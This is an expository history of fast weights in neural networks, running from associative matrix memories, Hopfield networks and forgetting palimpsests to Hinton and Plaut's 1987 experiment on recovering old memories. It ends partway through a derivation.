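# Fast weights and fast weight programmers, from the 1980s to test-time training

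## Weights, activity and associative memory

Fast weights are connection strengths in an artificial neural network that change in response to recent input, within seconds or within a single input sequence. They serve as a temporary memory. Ordinary weights, called slow weights, are learned over a long period of training and then stay fixed, or nearly fixed, while the network is in use. In a fast weight programmer, one network (the slow net) learns to produce weight changes for another network (the fast net) or for another part of itself. Theorists of the brain proposed rapidly changing synapses in the early 1980s, and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the first fast weight programmer in 1991. Since about 2020 the idea has returned in language models, some of which change part of their own weights as they process a text. Both old and new systems build on the trained neural network and on a much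 simpler device, a matrix that stores pairs of patterns by addition.

### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of simple processing elements, or units, and the connections between them. Each unit has an activity, a number loosely comparable to the firing rate of a neuron. Each connection has a weight, a number loosely comparable to the strength of a synapse. A unit computes its activity by multiplying the activity of every unit that feeds it by the weight on the connection, adding up the products, and passing the total through a nonlinear function (e.g., one that squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1). For a whole layer of units this comes to

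y = σ(W x)

where x is the list, or vector, of input activities, W is the matrix of weights, and σ is the nonlinear function, which acts on each entry separately.

Useful weights come from training. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the procedure that, in one version or another, still trains most networks. It starts from a set of inputs with a desired output for each, and it measures the error E as half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs. A forward pass computes the activities layer by layer from the input upward. A backward pass then applies the chain rule of calculus from the output downward, and yields for every weight the derivative ∂E/∂w, i.e. how steeply the error would rise if that weight grew a little. Each weight then takes a small step the other way:

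Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

with ε a small positive number, the learning rate. The repeated stepping is gradient descent, and the backward computation of the derivatives is backpropagation. Its main attraction in 1986 was that it reached the hidden units, those between input and output, for which the task itself specifies no correct activity.

Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with six input units, each on or off, to report whether the pattern across them was mirror-symmetrical. Two hidden units were enough, but learning took 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible patterns, with a small adjustment to the weights after each sweep. The trained weights encode a general test for symmetry, but not which pattern the network has just processed.

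### Where a network keeps the recent past

For many tasks that is a serious gap. A network that predicts the next word of a sentence needs the earlier words, and in a purely layered network the previous input has no influence on the current output. The usual remedy is a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back to itself at each time step t:

s_t = σ(R s_{t−1} + W x_t)

The hidden state s_t is a vector that depends on the new input x_t and the previous state, and so indirectly on all earlier inputs. Backpropagation also works for recurrent networks. Rumelhart and colleagues pointed out that a recurrent network running for three steps is equivalent to a layered network with one layer per step, provided that all the layers share the same weights and the computer stores the activities from every step for the backward pass.

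*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) emphasises that after training, the weights R and W are frozen and only the state vector still varies. It adds that nobody now uses this plain recurrent network unmodified, because the error derivatives tend to vanish over many time steps. Gated designs such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM) cope better, but they also store the recent past in vectors of activity. *Learning to Control Rapidly Changing Synaptic Connections* (Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022) traces the choice to store the past in activity to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, in a founding paper on neural networks, proposed loops of activity as a substitute for changing synapses.

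A conventional network therefore has two time scales. Activity changes at every step, and weights change over the course of training. Fast weights add a third time scale between them. Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, give two reasons for adding it. One is that weights have more room than activity for short-term memory. A state of H units holds H numbers, while the connections among those units hold H², so a network with 1,000 hidden units can store a thousand numbers in its activity and a million in its weights.

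Their other reason, unlike the one about storage capacity, depends on biology. Working memory and attention operate over a tenth of a second to some minutes. Neural activity is usually too brief for this, at about ten milliseconds unless a circuit sustains itself, and lasting synaptic change is slow, occurring over minutes to hours. Synapses also change at intermediate speeds, for example through calcium left in the nerve terminal after it fires. This makes the proposal plausible for brains but does not prove it, and Irie and Schmidhuber still describe the exact role of synaptic change in memory as unclear.

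### The outer product memory

A weight that is to record something the network meets only once cannot wait for 1,425 sweeps. It needs an update rule, a formula that turns the current weights and the new input into the next weights in a single step. The simplest one comes from work on associative memory, a store that returns a value when given the key that belongs to it, or something close to that key. Key and value are both vectors. To write the value v under the key k, one adds their outer product to the weight matrix:

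W ← W + v kᵀ

The outer product v kᵀ is the matrix made by multiplying every entry of v by every entry of k. The connection from key unit j to value unit i grows by the product of the two units' activities. Rules of this form are called Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who suggested in 1949 that connections between cells strengthen when the cells are active together. To look up a value, one multiplies the weight matrix W by a query vector q, and the result W q is the answer.

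A small example shows how this works and how it goes wrong. Keys have two entries and values are single numbers, so W is a row of two numbers, initially (0, 0). Storing the value 2 under the key (1, 0) adds (2, 0) to W. Storing the value 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8) adds (3, 4), so W becomes (5, 4). The query (1, 0) then returns 5 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 5 instead of the stored 2, and the query (0.6, 0.8) returns 5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 6.2 instead of the stored 5.

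The errors come from the overlap between the keys. Both keys have length one, and their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) is 0.6. Reading the first key therefore picks up 0.6 of the other value, an unwanted 3 on top of the correct 2. Reading the second picks up 0.6 of 2, an unwanted 1.2 on top of the correct 5. This is interference, the error in one stored item caused by storing others in the same weights. For any number of pairs whose keys have length one,

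W kⱼ = vⱼ + Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · kⱼ), summed over all i other than j

and the sum is the interference. It vanishes when the keys are orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two of them is zero. With (0, 1) as the second key instead of (0.6, 0.8), W would be (2, 5) and both readings would be exact.

Memories of this kind are older than the term "fast weights". Karl Steinbuch published the Lernmatrix ("learning matrix") in 1961. It got little notice abroad at first because he published it in German, according to his obituary by Widrow, Hartenstein and Hecht-Nielsen (2005), *1917 Karl Steinbuch 2005*. The Lernmatrix and the associative net of Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, both used a matrix of switches. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, replaced the switches with accumulated products, which gives the rule above.

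Kohonen showed that recall is perfect, up to a scaling constant, when the keys are orthogonal and of equal length, and he called the error in other cases crosstalk. In the same year Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, arrived at the product rule from a model of one group of neurons projecting to another. He argued that if the other stored patterns act as random noise, the best weights for detecting an input point in the same direction as that input, because this maximizes their dot product with it for a given amount of noise. Changing each synapse in proportion to the product of the activities on its two sides achieves this using only information available at the synapse.

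In a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, David Willshaw described his network as storing names with telephone numbers after seeing each pair once, and mixing them up when there were too many. Under the outer product rule, exact recall requires orthogonal keys, so a memory with d-dimensional keys can hold at most d pairs. It can hold many more if recall only requires picking the right value from a list of known candidates.

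Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, worked out how large a d × d matrix must be to store n pairs of random vectors. Roughly, the correct candidate scores 1, while each wrong one scores around zero with a spread of √n/d. The largest of n wrong scores is about √(2 log n) times the spread, so the correct candidate no longer scores highest once d² falls to about 2n log n. They proved that this threshold is sharp as the matrix grows, meaning that some matrix can retrieve every pair if d² is above the threshold but not if it is below.

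Taken at face value, the formula allows up to about 46,000 pairs for d = 1,000, but only with the best possible matrix, which has to be constructed with all the pairs available at once. A network can write the plain sum of outer products one item at a time. For that sum, Barnfield and colleagues proved that recall succeeds once d² exceeds 8n log n, which allows about 13,000 pairs at the same size. Both figures assume random vectors. Similar keys would presumably do worse, for the reason shown in the two-number example.

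### The Hopfield network

A pattern can also serve as its own key, so that part of it retrieves the rest. Kohonen had already tried this on a grid of 140 elements, with two stored patterns and only 4,000 randomly placed connections. Keys that resembled a stored pattern brought back most of it. The best-known version is the physicist John Hopfield's network, described in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). It has N units that are either on (1) or off (0), each connected to all the others. Each stored pattern adds 1 to the weight between two units if they agree in that pattern and subtracts 1 if they differ. This is the outer product rule again, with "off" counted as −1 and no connection from a unit to itself.

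What Hopfield changed was the reading. A linear memory performs one multiplication and stops, and a query that blends two keys in the proportions 0.6 and 0.4 returns the same blend of the two values, which is generally meaningless. In the Hopfield network the query sets the initial activity, and the units then update one at a time, in random order. Each turns on if its weighted input is above zero and off if it is below. This continues until no unit changes any more. It has to end, because every change lowers the quantity

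E = −½ Σ Wᵢⱼ Vᵢ Vⱼ

Each change in the units' activities lowers a quantity that Hopfield compared to the energy of a physical system. Because the network has finitely many states, it must eventually stop changing. Stored patterns lie at low points of this energy, so a damaged pattern tends to return to the intact one. In simulations with 30 units and five stored patterns, a network that started with at most five units different from the nearest stored pattern reached that pattern more than 90% of the time. With twelve units different, it did so 20% of the time.

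Interference also limits storage here. When a network of N units is in one of its n stored patterns, that pattern contributes an input of about N/2 to each unit, in the correct direction, and the other patterns add random noise of typical size √((n − 1)N/2). The ratio of signal to noise depends on how n compares with N, so the number of patterns a network can hold grows in proportion to its number of units. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15N patterns before errors become severe. In a network of 100 units, five stored patterns were almost always stable. When fifteen were stored, about half settled into states with fewer than five errors, and the rest changed into quite different states.

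Overloading also creates spurious memories, because the sum of many patterns has low points that match none of them. *Learning About Learning* (2026) compares this to recalling a random person on seeing a familiar face. Past the limit, each added pattern harms all the others, and Hopfield noted that the whole store becomes irretrievable unless the network can forget old patterns. Ba and colleagues observe that no rule can be expected to store more than N patterns of N real numbers in N² weights, and that rules that correct errors repeatedly come closer to that bound than a single addition does.

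Hopfield assumed that earlier experience or inheritance had set the weights, and only the activity changes during recall. In that respect, his network has the two conventional time scales. But its storage rule needs only one presentation of each pattern, and the formula allows a network to apply it in the middle of a task.

### Attention

Attention, the central operation in the transformer networks behind today's language models, is a closely related kind of lookup. The reading W q of an outer product memory equals the sum of all stored values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, use this identity to place the memories of 1972 and modern attention in one family. Attention stores every key and value separately and compares the keys with the query when it reads. Irie and Gershman break this into steps.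 Attention first takes the dot product of the query with each key. A function called the softmax then sharpens these scores and turns them into positive shares that add up to one. The result is the average of the values weighted by those shares. In the small example above, the query (1, 0) matches its own key with a score of 1 and the other key with 0.6. Adding the values in those raw proportions gives 2 + 3 = 5, the same wrong answer that the matrix gave. A sharp enough weighting puts nearly everything on the better match and returns a number close to 2. However, attention's list of keys and values grows with every item in the sequence, while W stays the same size however much the network adds to it.

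## Fast synapses and fading memories in the early 1980s

Recall in a Hopfield network changes the activity of the units but not the weights. In 1981, a year before Hopfield's paper, Christoph von der Malsburg of the Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry in Göttingen proposed that in the brain the connections also change, within a fraction of a second, while a person looks at a scene. He expected this to increase memory capacity, but he proposed it mainly because a set of active cells does not show which of them belong together.

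### The binding problem

The binding problem would arise in a brain area with one cell for each kind of jacket and one for each kind of trousers. If two people came into view, one in a red jacket and blue trousers and the other in a green jacket and brown trousers, four cells would become active. The same four would become active if the people swapped trousers, so a later stage of processing that received only this pattern could not tell the two scenes apart.

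In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) argued that conventional brain theory is deficient because it cannot express relations between active cells. Adding a cell for every combination would require far too many cells. For example, 50 kinds of jacket and 50 kinds of trousers would need 2,500 cells for the possible outfits, compared with 100 for the separate garments. Each outfit's cell would also have to exist before anyone had seen that outfit.

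His alternative uses the fine timing of the signals. Nerve cells send brief pulses, and two cells with the same average rate can fire at the same moments or at unrelated ones. If the cells for the red jacket and the blue trousers fire together, and those for the green jacket and the brown trousers fire together at other moments, the timing shows who is wearing what. If the two people swapped trousers, the same four cells would fire in different pairs.

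### A synapse with two variables

Something has to bring the right cells into step, and in von der Malsburg's theory rapidly changing synapses do this. He split the effective strength w of a synapse into two factors:

w = a s

The permanent factor s changes slowly through ordinary learning and is the basis of long-term memory. The factor a changes within fractions of a second. It rises when the signals of the two cells correlate and falls when they don't, until the synapse no longer conducts. When the cells are silent, a drifts back to a resting value over a period typical of short-term memory. Von der Malsburg called the rapid changes in a synaptic modulation.

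As an invented example, suppose s is 0.8 and a is 0.5 at rest, so w is 0.4. If the two cells start to fire together, a might rise to 1 and w to 0.8. The stronger connection makes the cells more likely to keep firing together, which keeps a high. If their firing is unrelated, a falls towards 0, which effectively removes the connection. Small coincidences in timing can therefore produce distinct groups of cells while s stays at 0.8.

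Von der Malsburg expected several benefits from this. Groups of synchronised cells could separate a figure from its background. Flexible connections could help with the invariance problem, which is how to recognise an object despite changes in, for example, its position. And because a switched-off synapse adds nothing to the input of the receiving cell, memories not in use would interfere less with those in use.

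Because s and a are multiplied, however, w is zero wherever s is zero. Modulation can select among the connections that development and slow learning have provided, but it cannot link two cells that have no connection. In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut gave each connection a fast and a slow weight and added the two instead of multiplying them.

Von der Malsburg did not identify the physical process that changes a, and he did not simulate a network of such synapses. The positive feedback could plausibly go wrong, for example by pulling all the active cells into one large group, and only a simulation or a mathematical analysis could show under what conditions it does not. In 1986, von der Malsburg and Schneider simulated how a network might separate sounds from different sources. Looking back on that paper in 2021, von der Malsburg described the question as how the brain's physical states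 express mental content. He has kept to the general idea, arguing in *Concerning the Neuronal Code* (2018) that the code consists of structured fragments of network, which form by self-organisation.

### Feldman's temporary links

Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, proposed in a 1982 article that the brain forms new links quickly by running them through existing intermediate units. A unit can influence only the units it is connected to, and the brain has no time to grow a new fibre when someone has to link a new name to a face.

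Random wiring makes this feasible if each unit has enough branches. Let every unit connect to B randomly chosen units in the next layer, out of N, and let F = B/N. The formula for the probability that no path leads from one given unit to another through K intermediate layers, as Feldman (1983), in the corrections to *Dynamic Connections in Neural Networks*, gives it, is

P = (1 − F)^(B^K)

The exponent B^K is the number of units that the signal reaches in the last intermediate layer, and each of them has no connection to the target with probability 1 − F. With a thousand branches per unit and a million units per layer, a direct connection is absent 99.9% of the time. One intermediate layer lowers the chance of finding no path to 37%, and two lower it to practically zero. Even with 100 million units per layer, the chance of finding no path through two intermediate layers is less than one in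 ten thousand. The formula assumes that no two branches reach the same unit, which overstates the number of units reached, but not by enough to matter here.

To set up a link, the network has to select one of these many paths. In Feldman's scheme, each intermediate unit can be idle, low, high or blocked. A signal from one end of the path puts an idle unit into the low state, and signals from both ends put it into the high state. A further signal blocks it, presumably to keep rival links from using it. The link lasts as long as the units keep their states. Strictly speaking, this is a temporary connection without fast weights, since the units' activity stores the link and no weight has to change.

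The article also covered lasting change. In *Rochester Connectionist Papers*, an annotated list of their group's work, Feldman, Ballard and colleagues (1985) describe it as the basic reference for short- and long-term memory change, dynamic links and the recruiting of concept nodes, and as "riddled with misprints". Recruiting means that a spare unit comes to represent a new combination. In Feldman's worked example, every unit passes on 0.2 of its potential to its neighbours and loses 2 at each time step. Two units stay at 10. A unit that happens to receive input from both gains 4 and loses 2 per step, and with a little extra input from a neighbour it climbs from 4 to 6, 8.6 and 10. A unit with input from only one gains 2, loses 2 and stays at 2.

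So the network finds the suitably connected unit without anyone designating it beforehand. This change is short-term and fades when the activity does. For the unit to keep its new role, its incoming connections have to strengthen, which is a separate and slower process.

### Why an overloaded network loses everything

In the mid-1980s, physicists used the Hopfield network to calculate how many temporary changes can share one set of weights. If "off" counts as −1 and the signal from a stored pattern has size 1, the noise from n patterns in a network of N units has a typical size of √(n/N). For 1,000 units, the noise is about 0.22 with 50 patterns, 0.37 with 138 and 0.71 with 500.

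Signal and noise are the same for every pattern, so once the noise is too large, the network loses all its memories together rather than the oldest first. *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network* (Lepre, 2026) gives the limit as about 0.138N patterns, from the theory of Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky. Hopfield's estimate was slightly higher, at 0.15N.

A network that stores patterns continuously, as a short-term memory must, would therefore work for the first 138 patterns and then fail permanently. Hopfield had already mentioned a remedy in 1982, which was to restrict each weight to whole numbers from −3 to 3 and ignore any step that would take it outside that range. The network then retains only recent patterns, with slightly more noise. Two groups took up the idea of forgetting in 1986, one by letting old weights decay and the other by limiting the size of the weights.

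### Weights that decay

Jean-Pierre Nadal, Gérard Toulouse, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Stanislas Dehaene called their networks palimpsests, after parchments that scribes scraped and wrote on again. In one of their schemes each new pattern enters with a greater intensity than the last, growing exponentially. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter in a network whose units respond to the sign of their input, so one can equally well keep the intensity constant and shrink everything already stored. This gives the decaying Hebbian rule:

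A ← λA + η h hᵀ

Here A is the matrix of weights, h is the vector of unit activities in the new pattern, η sets how strongly the network writes it, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. After many patterns,

A = η (h₀ h₀ᵀ + λ h₁ h₁ᵀ + λ² h₂ h₂ᵀ + …)

where h₀ is the newest pattern and h₁ the one before it. With λ = 0.9 and η = 1, a pattern starts with a weight of 1. The next pattern reduces this to 0.9 and the one after that to 0.81. Ten patterns later it is 0.35, and after fifty it is 0.005. With λ = 0.99, the weight after fifty patterns is still 0.61. Ba and colleagues used the same rule in 2016 for the fast weights of a recurrent network.

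The decay also bounds the noise, because the contributions of old patterns shrink fast enough that their total stays finite, however many the network has seen. Mézard, Nadal and Toulouse (1986), in *Solvable models of working memories*, worked out the consequences for large networks. They set λ ≈ exp(−ε²/2N), where N is the size of the network and a larger ε means faster forgetting. The newest pattern has a signal of 1, and the noise has a typical size of 1/ε. After p more patterns, the signal falls to λᵖ while the noise stays the same.

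Retrieval requires the signal to be roughly 2.5 times the noise. If ε is below about 2.46, the network can't retrieve any patterns, even the newest, because it forgets too slowly and too many old patterns still contribute noise. If ε is very large, the newest pattern is very clear but older ones fade quickly. The best compromise is ε ≈ 4.1, which lets the network retrieve about the last 0.059N patterns. Mézard and colleagues found the same figure, give or take 0.005, in simulations with up to 320 units.

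For 1,000 units, λ ≈ 0.992 and the memory holds 59 patterns. The 59th pattern back still has about 61% of its original weight. Dividing 0.61 by the noise of 1/4.1 gives 2.5, which is just at the threshold for retrieval, so any further loss takes the pattern below it. A faded pattern therefore stays in the weights long after the network loses the ability to retrieve it.

The network has lost more than half the capacity of a plain Hopfield network, which stores 138 patterns. Mézard and colleagues showed that in their family of models, for very accurate retrieval, capacity reaches its maximum only when all the stored patterns have equal weights, so a memory that favours recent patterns must lose some capacity. Repetition recovers part of the lost capacity. The network never loses a pattern that returns at short enough regular intervals, and these intervals can be much longer than the time for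 which it would retain a single presentation. Repeating a whole set of patterns many times at very low intensity brings the capacity close to that of the plain network, but the network is then no longer learning from single presentations.

Slow forgetting is also harmful in a more realistic network. *Forgetting leads to chaos in attractor networks* (2021) describes a network with a decaying Hebbian rule in which recall depends on a forgetting time constant τ. When τ is below 0.34, the network recalls recent memories as steady patterns of activity. Between 0.34 and 0.68, it recalls older memories chaotically, meaning that the activity fluctuates irregularly but still resembles the stored pattern. In this range, a cue for an even older memory retrieves one of the most recent ones instead. Between 0.68 and 1.58, recall of even the newest memories is chaotic, and above 1.58 the network can't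 retrieve any memories.

### Weights with a limit

Parisi (1986), in *A memory which forgets*, obtained a similar result without decay by capping the strength of each synapse. Each new pattern moves every weight one step up or down, unless the step would take the weight past its limit. Hopfield had already sketched this remedy, and Mézard and colleagues conceded in a note that the first paper on palimpsests should have drawn attention to it.

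Limiting a weight's size can erase its record of a pattern because later patterns can push different values to the same limit. For example, if a weight stands at 2 with a limit of 3, the next pattern might raise it to 3 or lower it to 1. The difference between 3 and 1 is all that this weight records about the pattern. If the two patterns after that both push the weight upwards, a weight at 3 stays there because the limit blocks both steps, while a weight at 1 rises to 2 and then to 3. The weight is now 3 in either case, so its record of the earlier pattern is lost and no later step can restore it.

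Since the patterns are random, each weight wanders randomly between its limits. Lepre measures the limit by a number c such that a weight can move c√N steps away from zero. A random walk needs a number of steps of the order of the square of the distance to cross a given range, so a pattern fades after roughly c²N later ones. More exactly, after xN further patterns the average trace that remains is

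(8/π²) exp(−π² x / 8c²)

plus smaller terms that matter only for very recent patterns. With c = 0.35, about 54% of a pattern's trace is left after 0.04N further patterns and about 11% after 0.2N.

Raising the limit lengthens the memory but makes it noisier. Lepre found that the network's memory reaches furthest back at c ≈ 0.35 and that the network retrieves nothing once c exceeds 0.755. Randomness in the units' behaviour can shorten the reach tenfold, but it hardly changes the best limit. For 100 units, c = 0.35 gives a limit of 3.5 steps, and Hopfield had recommended 3 for a network of that size.

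In Parisi's simulations, the last 0.04N patterns remained retrievable, or 40 patterns for 1,000 units, and the total confusion of the plain network never occurred. As with decay, the noise is the same for patterns of every age, and old memories are lost only because their signal fades. However, the figure of 40 somewhat overstates the network's useful memory. Marinari (2019), in *Forgetting memories and their attractiveness*, found in simulations that a pattern's basin of attraction, the range of starting states from which the network reaches it, shrinks exponentially with the pattern's age. An old memory may still be stable when the network starts in it, but the network will not reach it from a damaged cue, and recovering a whole pattern from a damaged part was the main appeal of a Hopfield network.

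A limit on strength is easier to defend biologically than unlimited growth, but a synapse would still need many levels. With 10,000 units, c = 0.35 means 35 steps in each direction, or 71 different strengths. *Computational principles of biological memory* (2015) argues that a range of order √N is still unrealistically large.

Brunel and Nadal (1997), in *Modeling memory*, noted that the palimpsest models reproduce several findings about human memory besides the loss of old items to new ones. These include primacy effects, in which people remember the first items of a list better than those in the middle, and proactive interference, in which earlier material makes later material harder to remember. But Brunel and Nadal doubted that such simple models could account for the more complex phenomena described by the psychologist Alan Baddeley. In both kinds of network, the rule treats every pattern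 alike, so a pattern's survival depends only on its age and repetition, and the network does not learn which patterns are worth keeping.

### Short-term change in real synapses

Biologists have confirmed that synapses change quickly. In *Processing of Time Series by Neural Circuits with Biologically Realistic Synaptic Dynamics*, Natschläger, Maass and colleagues cite experiments in which a synapse's effective strength changed by several hundred percent on a short time scale. They trace the suggestion that networks might compute with such changes to Little and Shaw in 1975, six years before von der Malsburg's report.

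Their model of a synapse also has a lasting strength and fast multipliers, though it has two of the latter:

w(t) = W f(t) d(t)

The facilitation factor f grows when the sending cell fires and subsides afterward. The depression factor d falls as the cell fires and recovers during rest. Depending on the time constants of f and d, the same burst of input can produce a response that grows, shrinks, or rises and then falls.

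Natschläger and colleagues trained a network of ten hidden units with such synapses to compute randomly chosen functions of recent input, whose outputs depended on products of pairs of earlier input values. Gradient descent adjusted both the lasting strengths and the constants that govern f and d. The trained network followed its targets closely. On a benchmark from earlier work, it reached an error of 0.0010 with 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 0.0013 for a conventional design with 130. Adjusting the lasting strengths alone did not give good results, so the slow training had to shape the fast changes as well. These results show what such synapses could contribute to a computation, but not that brains train them in this way. Natschläger and colleagues described which properties of a synapse can be changed by learning as an open experimental question.

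Facilitation and depression depend on the past activity of the sending cell, whereas von der Malsburg's factor a and the outer product in the decaying Hebbian rule depend on the correlation between the sending and receiving cells. All the synapses that leave one cell have had the same input, so their short-term changes can record that this cell was recently active, but not which other cell was active with it. N cells therefore hold about N separate records, compared with the N² entries in a matrix of Hebbian fast weights. Although large, the measured changes do not by themselves supply the kind of memory that fast weights provide in a computer, and they would not solve the problem of the jackets and trousers.

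Researchers also disagree about how the brain maintains working memory. The traditional view is that neurons hold a memory by staying active. Brunel and Nadal pointed to recordings from the inferior temporal and prefrontal cortex of monkeys, where cells selective for a stimulus keep firing after it disappears, while the animal waits to respond. Network models in which slowly learned connections keep a group of cells active matched these recordings well, without any fast change in the synapses. In 2008 Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed instead that calcium left in the nerve terminals keeps the synapses of recently active cells facilitated for about a second, so an occasional burst of firing can refresh the memory. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a brain could use both mechanisms.

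However, the calcium account also requires slow learning to have already bound together the cells for each item. It is better at explaining how a person might keep a familiar word in mind than how they connect an unfamiliar name with an unfamiliar face after a single introduction. A new pairing seems to require a change specific to that pair, and whether cortical synapses can make such a change quickly enough remains unsettled.

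## Hinton and Plaut's experiment of 1987

Geoffrey Hinton's interest in fast weights began with a question about recursion, long before he and David Plaut simulated them at Carnegie Mellon University. A recursive procedure calls itself on a smaller part of the task, then resumes where it stopped. Hinton came to Edinburgh as a graduate student in 1972. In an interview with the University of Edinburgh (2024), he recalled that other students and some of the faculty dismissed neural networks because they could not do recursion. Most of these critics programmed in Lisp or a similar language and considered recursion the essence of intelligence.

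### Recursion in the same units

If an inner call uses the same units and weights as the outer one, it overwrites the activity that recorded what the outer call was doing. Hinton thought it biologically absurd to have a separate copy of the network for each level of nesting, so he kept the interrupted state in a short-term associative memory. As the program ran, this memory linked the simultaneous states of all the groups of units, including one group that served as a level counter. To return from an inner call, the network lowered the counter by one and set every other group to a neutral state. The stored associations then restored the other groups' earlier states, much as a Hopfield network completes a damaged pattern.

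Hinton tested this with a network that drew capital letters. The network treated an I as a T with an extra stroke across the bottom. To draw an I, it had to put the I aside, draw the T, recover the I's size, position and orientation, and add the last stroke. It worked, but Hinton had to specify what every group of units should do at every step because he did not yet know how to train hidden units. He presented the work in 1973, in his first talk to the research group, and by his own account nobody understood it.

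Hinton told the same story to Mitchell on the podcast series *Machine Learning* and called the program his first use of fast weights. He never published it, so the details come mainly from his memory some fifty years later and from a printout he has kept. His account has some earlier written support, because the 1987 paper refers to a working simulation of this kind, which James McClelland and Alan Kawamoto had described briefly the year before.

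In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut listed four proposed uses for fast weights. A network could store a new association after a single presentation, if it needed the association only temporarily. It could temporarily bind several properties into one object, as von der Malsburg and Feldman had suggested. It could support recursion by keeping a procedure's variables, and the stage the procedure had reached, in the fast weights while a subprocedure used the units. And it could limit the interference that new learning causes with a learning method called "shortest descent", which Hinton and Plaut left to a separate paper.

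Their experiment tested a fifth use, reviving old knowledge that later learning had damaged. Hinton has kept returning to these ideas. Carnegie Mellon University's page *Geoffrey Hinton* summarises "Fast Weights", his lecture as winner of the 2021 Dickson Prize, and mentions both access to old memories and true recursion.

### Two weights on every connection

In Hinton and Plaut's network, each connection has a slow weight s and a fast weight f, and the effective weight is their sum:

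w = s + f

Unlike in von der Malsburg's product, a fast weight can act here even where the slow weight is zero. Backpropagation gives the derivative of the error with respect to w. Since s and f affect the output only through their sum, they share that derivative, and they differ only in how they respond to it. In the simplest form,

s ← s − ε_s ∂E/∂w

f ← (1 − h)(f − ε_f ∂E/∂w)

The learning rate ε_f is larger than ε_s, and h is the fraction of the fast weight that decays at each update. Hinton and Plaut set h to 1%, so a fast weight that receives no further corrections halves about every 69 updates. (They also used momentum, which adds a proportion of the previous weight change to each new one.)

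These rules move knowledge from the fast weights to the slow ones without a separate mechanism. At first, the fast weights correct most of the error. As they decay, some of the error returns, and the slow weights correct a little more of it. By the end of a long training run, the errors are so small that they barely replenish the fast weights, and the slow weights hold all the knowledge.

The same arrangement can temporarily restore an old state. Suppose the original training left a slow weight at 0.80 and later learning moved it to 0.74. A fast weight of 0.06 brings the effective weight back to 0.80. As the fast weight decays, the effective weight returns to 0.74, the value that suits the newer knowledge. If this happened on every connection, the network would briefly recover all its old associations.

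Hinton and Plaut compared this to sharpening a blurred photograph. Someone whose camera has gone out of focus can photograph a screen they already have a sharp picture of, compare the two pictures, and work out a correction that sharpens any other picture from the same camera. It was unclear whether a few old associations would be enough to find the correction for a whole network.

### The experiment

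The network had 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units, with about 2,000 connections. It had to learn 100 pairs of random ten-bit strings, with one string in each pair as the input and the other as the output. The pairs followed no rule, so knowing some of them would not help anyone guess the others.

After 1,300 sweeps through the set, the network had learned all 100 pairs and the fast weights were very close to zero. Hinton and Plaut then trained it on five new random pairs for 400 sweeps, without rehearsing the old ones, until the slow weights stored the new pairs too. This damaged recall of the old pairs. Finally, they retrained the network on some of the old pairs and measured the error on the rest.

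When Hinton and Plaut retrained the network on 50 pairs, the other 50 improved almost as much in the early sweeps. The result held even when they retrained it on only 10 pairs and left out 90. They attributed this to the knowledge of each pair being spread over many connections, so that retraining on any of the pairs pushes all the weights back towards their former values.

*Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) supports this for networks with a hidden layer. It separates recovery, which depends on the original learning, from generalisation, which would occur even if the network had never learned the items before. Recovery occurred without generalisation only in networks with hidden units, where it was greater the further the weights moved back towards their old values. This difference matters for Hinton and Plaut's mathematical analysis, which covers only networks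 without hidden units.

### Two lines in weight space

The analysis starts from a network with two input units and one linear output unit, whose two weights define a point on a plane. In an invented example, pair A requires the output 2 for the input (1, 0), and pair B requires 3 for the input (1, 1). The network gets pair A right wherever w₁ = 2, and pair B right wherever w₁ + w₂ = 3. These conditions define two straight lines that cross at (2, 1), the only weights that satisfy both.

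Suppose that later learning moves the weights to (3, 2). The outputs for pairs A and B are now 3 and 5, which are too high by 1 and 2. Retraining on pair A alone takes the weights straight to A's line, at (2, 2). The output for pair B falls to 4, which halves its error without any training on B. But if the weights had been at (3, −1), the output for pair B would have started at 2, too low by 1. Retraining on A would then have lowered it to 1 and doubled the error.

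Favourable starting points are more common than unfavourable ones. If the damage is equally likely to move the weights in any direction, the possible starting points form a circle around (2, 1), which the two lines cut into two large arcs and two small ones. Retraining on A helps B from anywhere on the large arcs, which make up three quarters of the circle in this example, whatever its size. Hinton and Plaut initially thought that the weights needed to be near the solution, but the argument only requires starting points spread evenly around it.

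The advantage shrinks during retraining. Each step moves the weights towards A's line by an amount proportional to their distance from it, which flattens the circle into an ellipse and leaves less of it in the favourable regions. In the example, a small step on A initially helps B for 75% of the starting points. This falls to 65% once half of A's error has gone, and to 53% once nine tenths has gone.

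### The size of the effect

For larger networks, Hinton and Plaut compared how much a little retraining on pair A improves pair B with how much the same retraining on B itself would improve it. They assumed a linear output unit that had learned both pairs perfectly, and then added independent random noise with mean zero to every weight. Slightly simplified, the calculation runs as follows. If a and b are the two input vectors and g is the vector of noise, the noise changes the outputs by a · g and b · g. A small step of gradient descent on A changes the weights by −ε (a · g) a, and this reduces the error on B by about

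ε (a · b)(a · g)(b · g)

The average of (a · g)(b · g) over the noise is σ² (a · b), where σ² is the variance of the noise. The average improvement in B is therefore εσ² (a · b)². A step on B itself would give εσ² (b · b)², so the ratio of the two is

(a · b)² / (b · b)²

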